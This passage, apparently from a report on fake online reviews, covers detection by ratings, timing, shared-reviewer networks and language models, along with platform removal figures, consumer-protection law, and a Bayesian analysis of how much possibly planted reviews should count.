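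All three tests check whether a machine wrote the review, not whether it is fake. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss most of the fake reviews traded in the Facebook groups, at least as the trade worked in 2020, because people wrote them.

### Ratings, dates and accounts

Detecting fake reviews from rating patterns requires all of a product's star ratings. A detector can look for an unusually large share of five-star reviews, or for a gap between early and later ratings. But good products also get many five-star reviews, and the products in the Facebook groups already averaged 4.4 stars before their sellers recruited reviewers. A seller can also make the pattern less obvious by asking a few reviewers for four stars.

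Detecting fake reviews by their timing requires the dates they were posted. If a product gets two reviews a week for months and then thirty in six days, the cause may be a fake review campaign or a price cut. A seller can avoid such a burst by recruiting a few reviewers each week, but then the extra sales arrive more slowly.

Review dates can also reveal manipulation across a whole site without identifying any single fake. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analysed 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified with unverified reviews just before and after OpenAI released new models or cut prices. In the week after these changes, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. Model releases accounted for most of the effect and also brought short bursts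 of reviewing. Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms were attacking rivals, which would fit Meng's finding that readers are bad at spotting fake complaints. But Trustpilot's filters may already have removed most of the fake praise, or dissatisfied customers may have been using the new models to write real complaints.

Account history covers how long a reviewer has been active, what they have reviewed and how often they give five stars. Some of this is public, but the platform also has private records, such as devices and sign-ins. New accounts look suspicious, so Ott and colleagues excluded first-time reviewers from their set of genuine reviews. *Reviews in motion* (2022) found that facts about the reviewer predict the decisions of Yelp's filter better than the language of the review does. That is evidence of what the filter reacts to, not necessarily of what fake reviews have in common.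 Sellers get around checks on account history by hiring established customers, as the Facebook recruiters did.

### Shared reviewers

An experienced paid reviewer's account looks convincing, but its review history links the products of everyone who has hired that person. The consumer group Which? checked for these links by hand in the cases of Gold Lion Labs and the tennis racket shop. In their network study, He and colleagues turned this approach into a general method.

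In one study, researchers classified products rather than reviews. The positive examples were products found in Facebook groups, so the labels came from observing sellers. For comparison, the researchers used the 2,714 competing products that appeared most often in the same search results. They then built a network that links two products if they share reviewers.

The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are linked to each other. Suppose a purifier shares reviewers with a dog bed, a lamp, a phone case and a humidifier. If five of the six pairs among those four products also share reviewers, the purifier's coefficient is 5/6, or about 0.83. A small pool of hired reviewers easily creates this many links among unrelated products, which ordinary shoppers rarely do. The next most useful measure was eigenvector centrality, which is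 higher for products linked to well-connected products.

He and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest:

| Information used | Overall accuracy | Review-buying products caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, dates and similar data | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| Wording | 77% | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 79% |
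| Everything | 86% | 83% | 88% |

Detection based on shared reviewers is only one point more accurate overall than detection based on ratings and dates. Its bigger advantage is that it is harder to evade. A seller can easily change the wording of reviews and spread out their dates, but to avoid shared reviewers, the seller has to find people whom no other seller is hiring. Brand-new accounts would avoid the overlap but stand out for their lack of history. Agents could still reduce the links by giving each reviewer fewer jobs, but they would have to recruit more people.

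Some of the comparison products may have bought reviews elsewhere, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be correct. The network also can't show who paid for the reviews. A seller could hire the same reviewers for a rival's product to make the rival look guilty, a risk that He and colleagues acknowledge.

A platform without labels can still use the method. He et al. used a program to sort the products in Amazon's home and kitchen category into 20 groups by similarity, and the two suspicious groups described earlier differed from the others only in their network measures. A classifier confirmed the suspicion, but it relied heavily on the same measures, so the check is partly circular.

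The method also works with public data alone. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) used it to recover 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 belonged to products seen in Facebook broker groups. The other 13 may have been false alarms or campaigns organised elsewhere. The 92.2% figure does not measure how many innocent reviewers the method would also flag, but the results weaken Amazon's argument that outsiders lack the data to detect fakes. Outsiders still need a large collection of reviews, which a shopping agent that can see only eight per product does not have.

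### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if most reviews are genuine. Suppose that 12% of reviews are fake, close to Alma Economics' estimate for Amazon, and that a detector is right 93% of the time on both fake and genuine reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews, 120 are fake and 880 are genuine. The detector flags about 112 of the fakes and, by mistake, about 62 of the genuine reviews. The share of flagged reviews that are fake is therefore

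(0.12 × 0.93) / (0.12 × 0.93 + 0.88 × 0.07) ≈ 64%

More than a third of the reviews the detector flags are honest, but only about 1% of the reviews it passes are fake.

Detectors that use only a review's text do worse. In Qu and colleagues' test, 86% of the reviews GPT-5 mini flagged were fake, but half of all the reviews in the test were fake. If only 12% were fake and its error rates stayed the same, about 46% of its flags would be right. For the people in Meng's experiment, the figure would be 12.5%, barely above the 12% base rate, so a reader's suspicion would be almost no evidence that a review is fake.

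Flags are more useful when counted by product. Take the ten purifiers from earlier, with 100 reviews each, where two have 60 fakes each and the other eight have none. The 93% detector would flag about 59 reviews on each page with fakes and about 7 on each page without them. Deleting every flagged review would remove about 56 genuine reviews from the honest sellers' pages, but the gap between 59 and 7 leaves little doubt about which sellers cheated. In practice the gap would be less clear, because detectors make the same mistake repeatedly. A detector that tends to flag short, gushing reviews might flag dozens on the page of a cheap gadget that people like.

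### What a model can infer from text alone

From the text alone, a language model can detect a review that describes a different product, contradicts the specifications or mentions that the reviewer received a free gift. Given many reviews at once, it can also detect an odd phrase that twenty of them share, which it would miss if it judged each review separately. Kostin and colleagues delete duplicates before training, which is reasonable for their purpose but removes one of the plainest signs of a fake-review campaign.

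A review's text can't show whether the seller refunded the purchase or whether one person controls two accounts. If a paid reviewer and an ordinary customer both write "very quiet, great for the bedroom", no model can tell from those words which of them was paid. The models in these tests are not the strongest available in late 2026. Newer ones may pick up subtler habits of style, but they would still have to guess about a payment that left no trace in the wording.

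Language models are much more useful for detecting fake reviews when they also see related reviews and data about who posted them. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that starts from one review and fetches the 25 most similar ones from the past 30 days. It adds the users, devices and internet addresses behind them, and other reviews linked to those, then gives everything to a language model to examine. In a test on part of a 300,000-review dataset, the system caught 90% of the fakes, and 98.8% of the reviews it flagged were fake. JD.com's existing system caught 83%, with 95.3% of its flags correct, and a method that judges each review separately caught 65%. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they labelled the reviews, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Performance fell further when they removed the users, devices and addresses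 than when they removed the similar reviews.

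## What platforms and regulators remove and punish

A platform that suspects a review is fake can block it before it appears, delete it later, close the reviewer's account, put a warning on the seller's page, or sue the broker who arranged it. Regulators can penalise the seller and, in some countries, the platform.

### From screening to lawsuits

Amazon reports that in 2024 it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews before they appeared in its store. Apple starts earlier, by blocking the accounts that fake reviewers need. According to *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Apple rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create customer accounts in 2025, deactivated another 40.4 million accounts for fraud and abuse, and terminated 193,000 developer accounts. Apple's figures cover fraud of every kind, so they don't show how many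 of the accounts were meant for writing reviews.

Reviews that pass the screen can still disappear later. Sterling (2026) reports in *Review Removals, SMB Misalignment, AEO a Mistake?, Local Product Inventory, ChatGPT Search* that two firms, Reviewflowz and Cartelis, tracked nearly 5 million Google reviews in the United States and Europe over two weeks in August 2026. Rijo (2026) adds in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* that reviews naming a member of staff disappeared at almost the same rate as others, despite a rule Google had introduced in April. Some writers may have deleted their own reviews, which outside observers could not distinguish from removals by Google.

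Trustpilot, a site where people review businesses, also puts warnings on the profiles of persistent offenders. It had 10,338 active warnings in 2025, 20% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). A warning does not necessarily change the score. Which? found a business with a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour that still had 4.9 stars from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed any other business had left 91% of its five-star ratings. A shopper might notice the alert, but a summariser given only the score and review texts could not detect it.

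Lawsuits mostly target brokers. Amazon says it took legal action against 115 of them in two years, and that its legal actions in 2024 stopped more than 40 brokers and related websites from trading in fake reviews. That year a court in Milan shut down one site, Realreviews.it, and permanently banned its operator from similar work. In 2025 Amazon and the travel site Tripadvisor jointly sued the operators of another, Comprarerecensioni.it, for allegedly offering refunds and other payments for five-star reviews on both platforms. Both companies belong to the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, which shares information about brokers and their methods. Its other members include Trustpilot, Booking.com and Expedia. The trade that Osborne describes continues despite these cases.

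### What the removal figures count

The platforms' totals are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Platform and year | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | More than 275 million suspected fakes blocked | Not given | Unknown |
| Google, apparently 2024 | 240 million reviews blocked or removed for policy violations | Not given | Unknown |
| Apple, 2025 | Nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews blocked | 1.3 billion ratings and reviews processed | 15% |
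| Trustpilot, 2024 | 4.5 million fake reviews removed | 61 million reviews | 7% |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million fake reviews removed | 70 million reviews submitted | 11% |

Google's figure is second-hand, from Times Commerce's *The Trust Paradox*, and may include reviews that violated Google's policies without being fake. Apple's figure includes star ratings as well as written reviews. Trustpilot's 2025 figures come from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), which describes the company's November 2026 report, and its 2024 figures come from SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see the reviews Yelp filters, but they can't examine the 275 million that never appeared on Amazon.

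The number of reviews a platform removes depends on both how many fakes people submit and what share of them it catches, so dividing removals by total reviews doesn't give the prevalence of fakes. Suppose Trustpilot caught 90% of the fakes it received in 2025 and removed no genuine reviews. Its 7.8 million removals would then imply about 8.7 million fakes, and 1.4% of the reviews left on the site would be fake. If it caught only half, it would have received 15.6 million fakes, and 12.5% of the remaining reviews would be fake. The published figures fit either case. Any genuine reviews among the 7.8 million would lower both estimates.

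For the same reason, the rise from 7% to 11% does not show that fakes became more common. Trustpilot introduced new detection tools in 2024, including one that looks for evidence of purchased reviews. It said its improved systems had increased automatic removals by 53% that year, according to TechInformed. Automated systems made 91% of the removals in 2025, so a change to the software can greatly affect the total. Trustpilot also warns that "bad actors" are using AI to work on a larger scale, which may well be true.

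The figures also leave out how long the fakes stayed up. Reviews that Amazon blocked never reached a reader, but those that He and colleagues saw it delete later had been up for a median of 53 days. If a seller's bought reviews stayed up that long, a summariser that refreshed its text weekly would publish seven or eight versions based on them. Once Amazon deleted the reviews, the next refresh could correct the shop's page, but not an answer that an assistant had already given a shopper.

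AI answers also spread reviews well beyond the site that polices them. In March 2026 the agency Seer Interactive, commissioned by Trustpilot, examined 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands. Trustpilot was cited at least twice as often as the next most cited review site, according to Business Quarter. Trustpilot benefits from that result, but if it is right, mistakes in Trustpilot's review filter can affect many assistants at once.

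### What the law prohibits

In the United States, the main law is the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by insiders or relatives who don't disclose the connection. According to Inside Privacy, it also bans other practices, including suppressing negative reviews and offering rewards on condition that a review expresses a particular sentiment. The refund-for-five-stars deals in the Facebook groups would break that last ban even if the reviewer loved the product.

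The rule allows the commission to go straight to federal court and seek penalties for each violation, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains. The maximum is $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each review as a violation, the 45 bought reviews of the purifier could cost the seller up to $2.39 million. A fake review of a cheap-to-make $25 product costs about $19, as worked out earlier, so a one in 2,700 chance of paying the maximum would double its expected cost. But the threat depends on the commission finding the seller and being able to collect.

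Public enforcement began slowly, with the commission sending its first ten warning letters on December 22, 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the commission issued an order the same day finding that an AI company, which had earlier settled with it, was not responsible for any fake reviews. On May 11, 2026, the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed a complaint under the rule and other laws against Premium Home Service and its owner, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*.

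Two cases in autumn 2026 combined claims about reviews with other allegations. In October a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the commission accuses of deceptive reviews and of making false promises to victims of sextortion. Newsroom America (2026) reports that in November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken shipping promises and misled customers about its supply chains. Because the settlement covers all of these claims, it doesn't show how much a company would pay for suppressing reviews alone.

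British law puts more responsibility on whoever publishes the reviews. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required businesses that publish consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and those that conceal an incentive. This applies to ordinary shops with a review section as well as to specialists such as Trustpilot.

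EU consumer law similarly bans traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews, and from saying that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce these bans. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and plans to appeal.

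These laws were written mainly for reviews, and they cover AI-generated summaries to different degrees. The British Act comes closest to covering them, because it applies to information derived from reviews as well as to the reviews themselves. That seems to include summaries, so a shop that published one without reasonable checks for fakes could be breaking the law. The American rule has no comparable duty to check. It doesn't ban a faithful summary of reviews that the shop doesn't know are fake, although a shop that told its summariser to omit complaints might be accused of suppressing them. In the EU, the general ban on misleading consumers could apply to a summary that misstates where its claims come from.

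Montti (2026) reports in *Google Expands Review Guidelines And Warns Of Manual Actions* that in July 2026 Google added more grounds for a manual action to its review guidelines. A manual action is a penalty that Google's staff impose on a site in search. The guidelines are not law, but a penalised page may become harder for an assistant to find through Google. They govern what websites publish, not what an assistant writes after reading those sites.

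### What a platform gains from policing reviews

In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) tried to measure whether Amazon profits from leaving fake reviews up. They separated two effects of these reviews: misinformation, which leads shoppers to overrate the products that have them, and mistrust, which leads shoppers to doubt every product's rating, including honest ones.

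They began with the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and the products that competed with them in search results. To estimate how many reviews of each product were fake, they looked for people who had left five-star reviews on several products that a network classifier had flagged. These reviewers wrote, on average, 47% of the five-star reviews of products whose sellers were known to buy them, but only 0.6% of the reviews of products from honest sellers. Removing the fake reviews lowered the ratings of the dishonest sellers' products by an average of 0.7 stars.

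To measure mistrust, the researchers showed 401 people product pages in July 2023 and asked how likely each product was to have bought reviews. They randomly varied the displayed rating and number of reviews to test the effect of each. The average answer was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them, so people could barely tell them apart. High ratings made people more suspicious. The number of reviews had little effect on their answers, although it would have been a useful clue, since products with bought reviews had a median of 77 reviews and their close competitors had a median of 274. In a later survey of 100 people, reading some of the reviews didn't help people tell the products apart either.

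The payment scheme was flawed because it rewarded exaggeration. Someone who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the product had bought reviews and 60 cents if it hadn't. A person who believed the chance was 40% would expect to earn 52 cents by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. This flaw is unlikely to explain why people couldn't tell the two groups apart, but it makes the average level of suspicion less certain.

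The next step was to model how a suspicious shopper reads a rating. Gandhi and colleagues define a product's quality, q, as the chance that a genuine reviewer gives it five stars, and simplify by treating all other reviews as negative. If a share θ of the reviews is fake, the share of five-star reviews on the page is

θ + (1 − θ)q

The average quality was 0.41 for products that bought reviews and 0.64 for those that didn't. Survey respondents guessed that 38% of the reviews were fake for a product that bought them. At that share, a purifier of quality 0.41 would show 63% five-star reviews, almost the same as the average product that didn't buy reviews.

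A shopper who sees 63% might think there is a 40% chance that the seller cheated. Their estimate of the purifier's quality would then be 0.4 × 0.41 + 0.6 × 0.63, or about 0.54. That is too high if the seller cheated and too low if the seller was honest. (The full model also takes account of the number of reviews and of how quality varies among products.)

Gandhi and colleagues put these estimates into a model of demand in which shoppers' choices depend on a product's expected quality, price, age and search position. They fitted it to weekly data on sales, prices and ratings. A 1% increase in expected quality raised a product's sales by about 1.5%, while a 1% increase in price cut them by 1.9% on average. They then simulated what would happen if Amazon changed its policy and sellers adjusted their prices. In the simulations, losing sales could also push a product down the search results and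 reduce its flow of new reviews.

The table compares three policies with the existing situation, in which there are fake reviews and shoppers are suspicious. The percentages are calculated from the study's simulated totals.

| Policy | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all fakes quietly, so shoppers stay suspicious | +0.84% | −0.79% |
| Remove all fakes and convince shoppers of it | +0.68% | +0.97% |
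| Leave the fakes but convince shoppers there are none | −0.12% | +1.67% |

Quiet removal costs Amazon money because inflated ratings no longer produce extra sales, while suspicious shoppers still buy less than they would if they trusted the ratings. For shoppers, quiet removal is slightly better than visible removal. When shoppers distrust ratings, good products stand out less and their sellers compete more on price. Suspicion also gives shoppers some protection while fake reviews remain. In a separate experiment, reported in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an educational intervention reduced the harm from fake reviews by 44%.

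Amazon would profit most by leaving fake reviews up and persuading shoppers that there are none, though Gandhi and colleagues doubt this could last, because disappointed customers would learn otherwise. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes a more realistic policy, in which Amazon advertises strict policing but blocks only enough fakes to remain credible. A platform therefore has a commercial reason to publicise large totals of blocked reviews, whether or not it catches most of the fakes.

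In the 2024 draft's simulations, Amazon's revenue rises by about 1% when fakes and mistrust are eliminated together, although the draft's text describes a small loss. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude in the later version that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform." So Amazon has a reason to remove fakes, provided that shoppers notice. If they don't, Amazon pays for a policy that mostly benefits others.

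The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Every market in the study contains a product known to buy reviews. Such products make up 19% of the sample, compared with at most about 5% in the network study of Amazon's home and kitchen category, so the effects on an average shopper are probably smaller. The revenue figures also leave out enforcement costs and the loss of customers who stop using Amazon after several bad purchases.

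Sellers have less incentive to buy fake reviews when a platform removes them quickly. In the model, most sellers who buy a fake review recover its cost within a few quarters through extra sales. If Amazon deleted every fake review within 53 days, many would never earn back their cost. Sellers may keep buying them because so many stay up much longer, or because they bring in sales faster than the model assumes.

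### What a surviving review shows

A summariser can assume that the reviews it receives have passed whatever checks the platform makes, and that the platform has removed some fakes. As the Trustpilot example shows, the summariser can't infer from this how many fakes are left.

The fakes that remain are also the ones the filter rated most genuine, so a summariser that rereads the same text is unlikely to find much that the platform missed. Information that emerges after a review is posted is more useful. A review that has been up for a year has had more time to attract complaints and later checks than one posted yesterday, so it deserves somewhat more trust. If the platform has deleted 30 of the 40 reviews that a purifier received in one week, the remaining ten deserve less trust. The platform's own summariser could use the platform's record of deletions, but an outside assistant would need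 to have saved earlier copies of the page.

Fake reviews are concentrated on the pages of sellers who buy them, so it is useful to know whether a particular purifier's seller does. That its reviews passed the filter is only weak evidence that the seller does not.

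## How much a possibly false review should count

Suppose a purifier has ten reviews and all ten praise it. How far they support the claim that it is a good purifier depends on how much more often good purifiers get ten such reviews than bad ones do. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives

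odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

A shopper who starts at even odds on a claim and reads reviews with a likelihood ratio of 4 should end at odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### Ten favourable reviews

Suppose honest reviewers praise a good purifier with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, since even a bad purifier pleases some buyers. An honest favourable review then has a ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, so it is twice as likely if the purifier is good. An honest complaint has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, so it is three times as likely if the purifier is bad.

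If the reviewers write independently, their ratios multiply. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the general formula for independent sources with equal error rates. With these numbers, n favourable reviews and m complaints have a combined ratio of 2ⁿ/3ᵐ, so ten favourable reviews and no complaints give 1,024.

Now suppose each review independently has a 0.3 chance of being a plant that praises the purifier whatever its quality. A favourable review then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the purifier is good and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 if it is bad. Each favourable review multiplies the odds that the purifier is good by about 1.48 instead of 2, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 51, which is still strong evidence.

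The result is very different if there is a 0.3 chance that all ten reviews are one campaign. Ten favourable reviews then have probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.375 if the purifier is good

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.300 if it is bad

and the ratio is only 1.25. The expected number of fakes is three out of ten in both cases, so an accurate figure for the share of fake reviews on a site would not tell a summariser which ratio to use.

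The last case drops the assumption that good and bad sellers cheat equally often. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, Amazon products with purchased reviews were worse on average than the rest, so campaigns are probably more common among bad products. If bad sellers run one with probability 0.5 and good sellers with probability 0.2, the ratio falls to about 0.57, and ten favourable reviews with no complaints make it less likely that the purifier is good.

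| Assumption | Chance of ten favourable reviews if good | If bad | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews are honest | 0.107 | 0.0001 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Each is a plant with probability 0.3 | 0.221 | 0.004 | 51 | 98% |
| All are one campaign with probability 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.300 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Campaign probability is 0.2 if good, 0.5 if bad | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.57 | 36% |

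Even a small chance of a campaign matters. If the chance is 5% instead of 30%, the ten reviews have a ratio of about 3, and if it is 1%, the ratio is about 12. If good and bad sellers are equally likely to run a campaign, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance of a campaign, however many reviews the page has. At 30%, that limit is 3.3.

Doubt about a single reviewer has the same effect. If there is a 0.3 chance that a review is fake, it can't be worth more than 3.3, even if an honest reviewer is never wrong. Ten mediocre reviews with separate risks of being fake are together worth 51. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, similarly compares one strong piece of evidence with ten weak ones of the same combined strength. Doubt about the witness weakens the strong piece much more.

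### When more praise is worse

With a 0.3 chance of a campaign, the ratio is 1.48 after one favourable review and peaks at 1.91 after three. It falls from the fourth review on, because the longer a run of unbroken praise is, the more likely it is to have come from a campaign rather than from honest buyers. In the case where bad sellers cheat more, the ratio drops below 1 at the fifth review. As the run gets very long, the ratio approaches 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, because the praise then shows only that there was a campaign.

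Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out this effect for other kinds of evidence in *Too good to be true*. In one example, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, so that nearly every witness picks the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned them to death.

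They also consider hidden failures that are more common under one hypothesis than the other, as fabricated reviews are for bad sellers. In their example, a laboratory test shows whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, but a few pots contain a contaminant that nearly always produces the British result. If 80% of the contaminated pots are British, a long run of British results pushes the probability that the pot is British towards 80% rather than certainty.

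A single complaint can change the calculation substantially. If a campaign would have written either all ten reviews or none, one complaint among nine favourable reviews rules a campaign out, and the ratio rises from 1.25 to 2⁹/3, or about 171. But if there is a 0.3 chance that a campaign wrote only the nine favourable reviews, the ratio is about 0.44, because the praise counts for little and the complaint is probably genuine. A lone complaint is therefore only weak evidence that the praise around it is genuine.

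The campaign cases in the table are deliberately extreme, since a seller who buys reviews usually has honest ones too. Gandhi and colleagues allow for this by giving each review on a cheating seller's page some probability of being fake. If that probability is 47%, the share of five-star reviews they estimated to be fake, and bad sellers cheat with probability 0.5 and good ones with probability 0.2, ten favourable reviews have a ratio of about 14. The praise regains some value because about half the reviewers on a cheating seller's page are real, and a bad purifier would have annoyed some of them. A summariser therefore needs to know both whether there was a campaign and how much of the page could have come from it.

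### What a complaint is worth

If sellers plant only praise, every complaint comes from an honest reviewer. Suppose 30% of a purifier's reviews are planted praise, and honest reviewers complain 60% of the time if the purifier is bad and 20% of the time if it is good. The probability that a review is a complaint is then 0.7 × 0.6 if the purifier is bad and 0.7 × 0.2 if it is good. The 0.7 cancels, so a complaint still favors "bad" over "good" by 3 to 1, as it would if no reviews were planted.

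The cancellation depends on good and bad sellers planting praise at the same rate. If plants make up half the reviews of bad purifiers and a fifth of the reviews of good ones, the ratio is (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.9 to 1. Planted praise makes complaints a smaller share of the bad purifier's reviews but doesn't remove any. The number of complaints per unit sold would therefore be as informative as it would be without the plants, but shoppers and outside assistants rarely know how many units a seller has sold.

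Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, reaches a similar result in a model where the fake reviewer chooses what to write. Some shoppers take every review at face value, and others are wary because they know it may be fake. If every fake gave the highest possible rating, wary shoppers would ignore that rating, so the fake reviewer spreads reviews over a range from moderately good to excellent. All reviews below that range are genuine, and even wary shoppers believe them completely. The range extends lower as more shoppers become wary, because fake reviewers then write more moderate praise. A summariser that distrusted only five-star reviews would give sellers a similar reason to buy four-star ones.

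Complaints are no longer especially informative if rivals plant some of them. If 30% of reviews are planted complaints, the probability that a review is a complaint is 0.72 for a bad purifier and 0.44 for a good one, so a complaint's weight, the ratio of the two, falls from 3 to about 1.6. Rivals also have more reason to attack a good product. If they attacked only good purifiers and wrote half of those purifiers' reviews, complaints would be equally likely for both kinds and would give no evidence about quality.

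Organised complaints are no more reliable than organised praise. Ten honest, independent complaints would favour "bad" by 59,049 to 1, but a 0.3 chance that all ten came from one attack reduces this to 1.01 to 1. The weight complaints deserve therefore depends partly on what an attack costs. Ten complaints with Amazon's verified label deserve more weight than ten on Google, where an attacker doesn't have to buy anything.

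### Default trust

The figure of 0.3 needs a basis, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much a hearer should trust testimony to begin with. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that we should judge testimony by how often we have found such reports to be true. He listed the circumstances that should raise suspicion: witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. The list suits online reviews well, except that it relies on signs a reader can see, and a paid reviewer's interest in the sale is hidden.

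Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought people have an innate tendency to believe what others tell them. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* turns this into a rule of accepting what others assert unless something counts against it. Children apply the rule without limit, and adults learn when to resist. Adults learn different reasons for resisting, which helps explain why two people can respond differently to the same report.

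Hume's reader estimates the chance that a review is fake from past experience with that kind of source, while Reid's reader starts close to zero and raises the estimate on seeing a warning sign. Where sellers are known to buy reviews, the two should reach similar estimates, because that knowledge is a warning sign. Reid's rule is riskier when a reader applies it one review at a time. Ten bought reviews may each look genuine, so the reader keeps the low estimate and counts them as ten honest reports. Evidence of a campaign often appears only when someone compares the reviews.

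### Witnesses who would say it anyway

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) offer a simple model of a source that may be unreliable. With probability r, the source always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability, a, whether the claim is true or false. They designed the model for scientific instruments, but it also describes a paid reviewer well. The paid reviewer praises the product whether or not it is good, which is the case where a equals 1. This differs from a liar who always says the opposite of the truth, because a reader could learn the truth by reversing the liar's reports.

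Suppose r is 0.7. One favourable report has a ratio of 1/0.3, or 3.3, and two reports from separate sources have a ratio of 11. Two reports from the same source still have a ratio of 3.3, because a promoter who praised the purifier once would certainly do so again. The ratio is the same if the promoter posts the second report under another name, but the reader is less likely to notice that both reports come from one source.

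When a is low, a second report from the same source can count for more than a report from a new source. In an example where r and a are both 0.2, Bovens and Hartmann find that two positive reports raise a hypothesis from 50% to 80% if one source gives both, but only to 77% if two sources give one each. An unreliable source would seldom say yes twice at random, so a source that does say yes twice is probably reliable. The second report might deserve this extra weight when a reviewer who pans most purifiers praises this one after a week and again after a year, but not when a seller pays the reviewer for five stars.

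Their model also shows that praise for more features can make a review weaker evidence of quality. Suppose a good purifier has each of two features, quietness and a long-lasting filter, with probability 0.5, and a bad one has each with probability 0.2. The reviewer is equally likely to be reliable or a promoter who praises everything. Praise for quietness is then 1.25 times as likely if the purifier is good than if it is bad, but praise for both features is only 1.20 times as likely. The ratio falls slightly because the second compliment also makes it more likely that the reviewer is a promoter, who would praise either purifier. A summariser that splits a long paid review into separate statements would count each compliment as additional support.

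### Telling agreement from copying

Two reports are independent, for this purpose, if they agree only because of the product's quality. The philosopher François Claveau describes a useful way to judge this, taken from Bovens and Hartmann, in which evidence is varied to the extent that its parts do not share possible reasons for being unreliable. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. Two strangers' reviews on one shop's page could both come from the same broker. A stranger's review and a laboratory test are less likely to share a source of error, though the same company could have paid for both.

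People who combine conflicting databases face the same problem, and one of their main clues is shared mistakes. Suppose 80% of honest buyers call a purifier quiet, while 2% wrongly write that it has four fan speeds when it has three. If one review calls the purifier quiet, a copy of it will too, but so will 80% of independent reviews. Copying therefore makes agreement about quietness only 1.25 times as likely, while it makes agreement on the wrong number of fan speeds 50 times as likely.

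When several independent witnesses report the same implausible detail, they can inspire more confidence than if they had agreed on a plausible one, because they are unlikely to have hit on it by chance. *Testimony*, a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), discusses such reports as "too odd not to be true". If three strangers mention that the purifier clicks twice when it switches off, it probably does. But if they all worked from one seller's script, their agreement would be evidence only that they had read it. A video of the purifier switching off, or a check of whether the reviewers have also worked for the same unrelated sellers, can sometimes distinguish the two cases.

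Varied wording does not show that reviews are independent, since forty people offered the same refund for a review can each write in their own words. Unless a model has some reason to think the reviews are independent, it would be wrong to count repetition as support, even if it has no measured repetition bias.

### What has to be estimated

The calculation needs several quantities, and reviews alone supply few of them.

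| Quantity | Where an estimate could come from | What review text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the product is good before reading | Brand, category, laboratory tests | Nothing |
| How often honest reviewers praise good and bad products | Reviews of products that a laboratory has also tested | Too little without a separate measure of quality |
| How often good and bad sellers plant praise | Broker groups, platform investigations | Nothing direct |
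| How many reviews one party ordered | Refunds, devices, dates, shared reviewers | Copied wording and shared mistakes, if the writers were careless |
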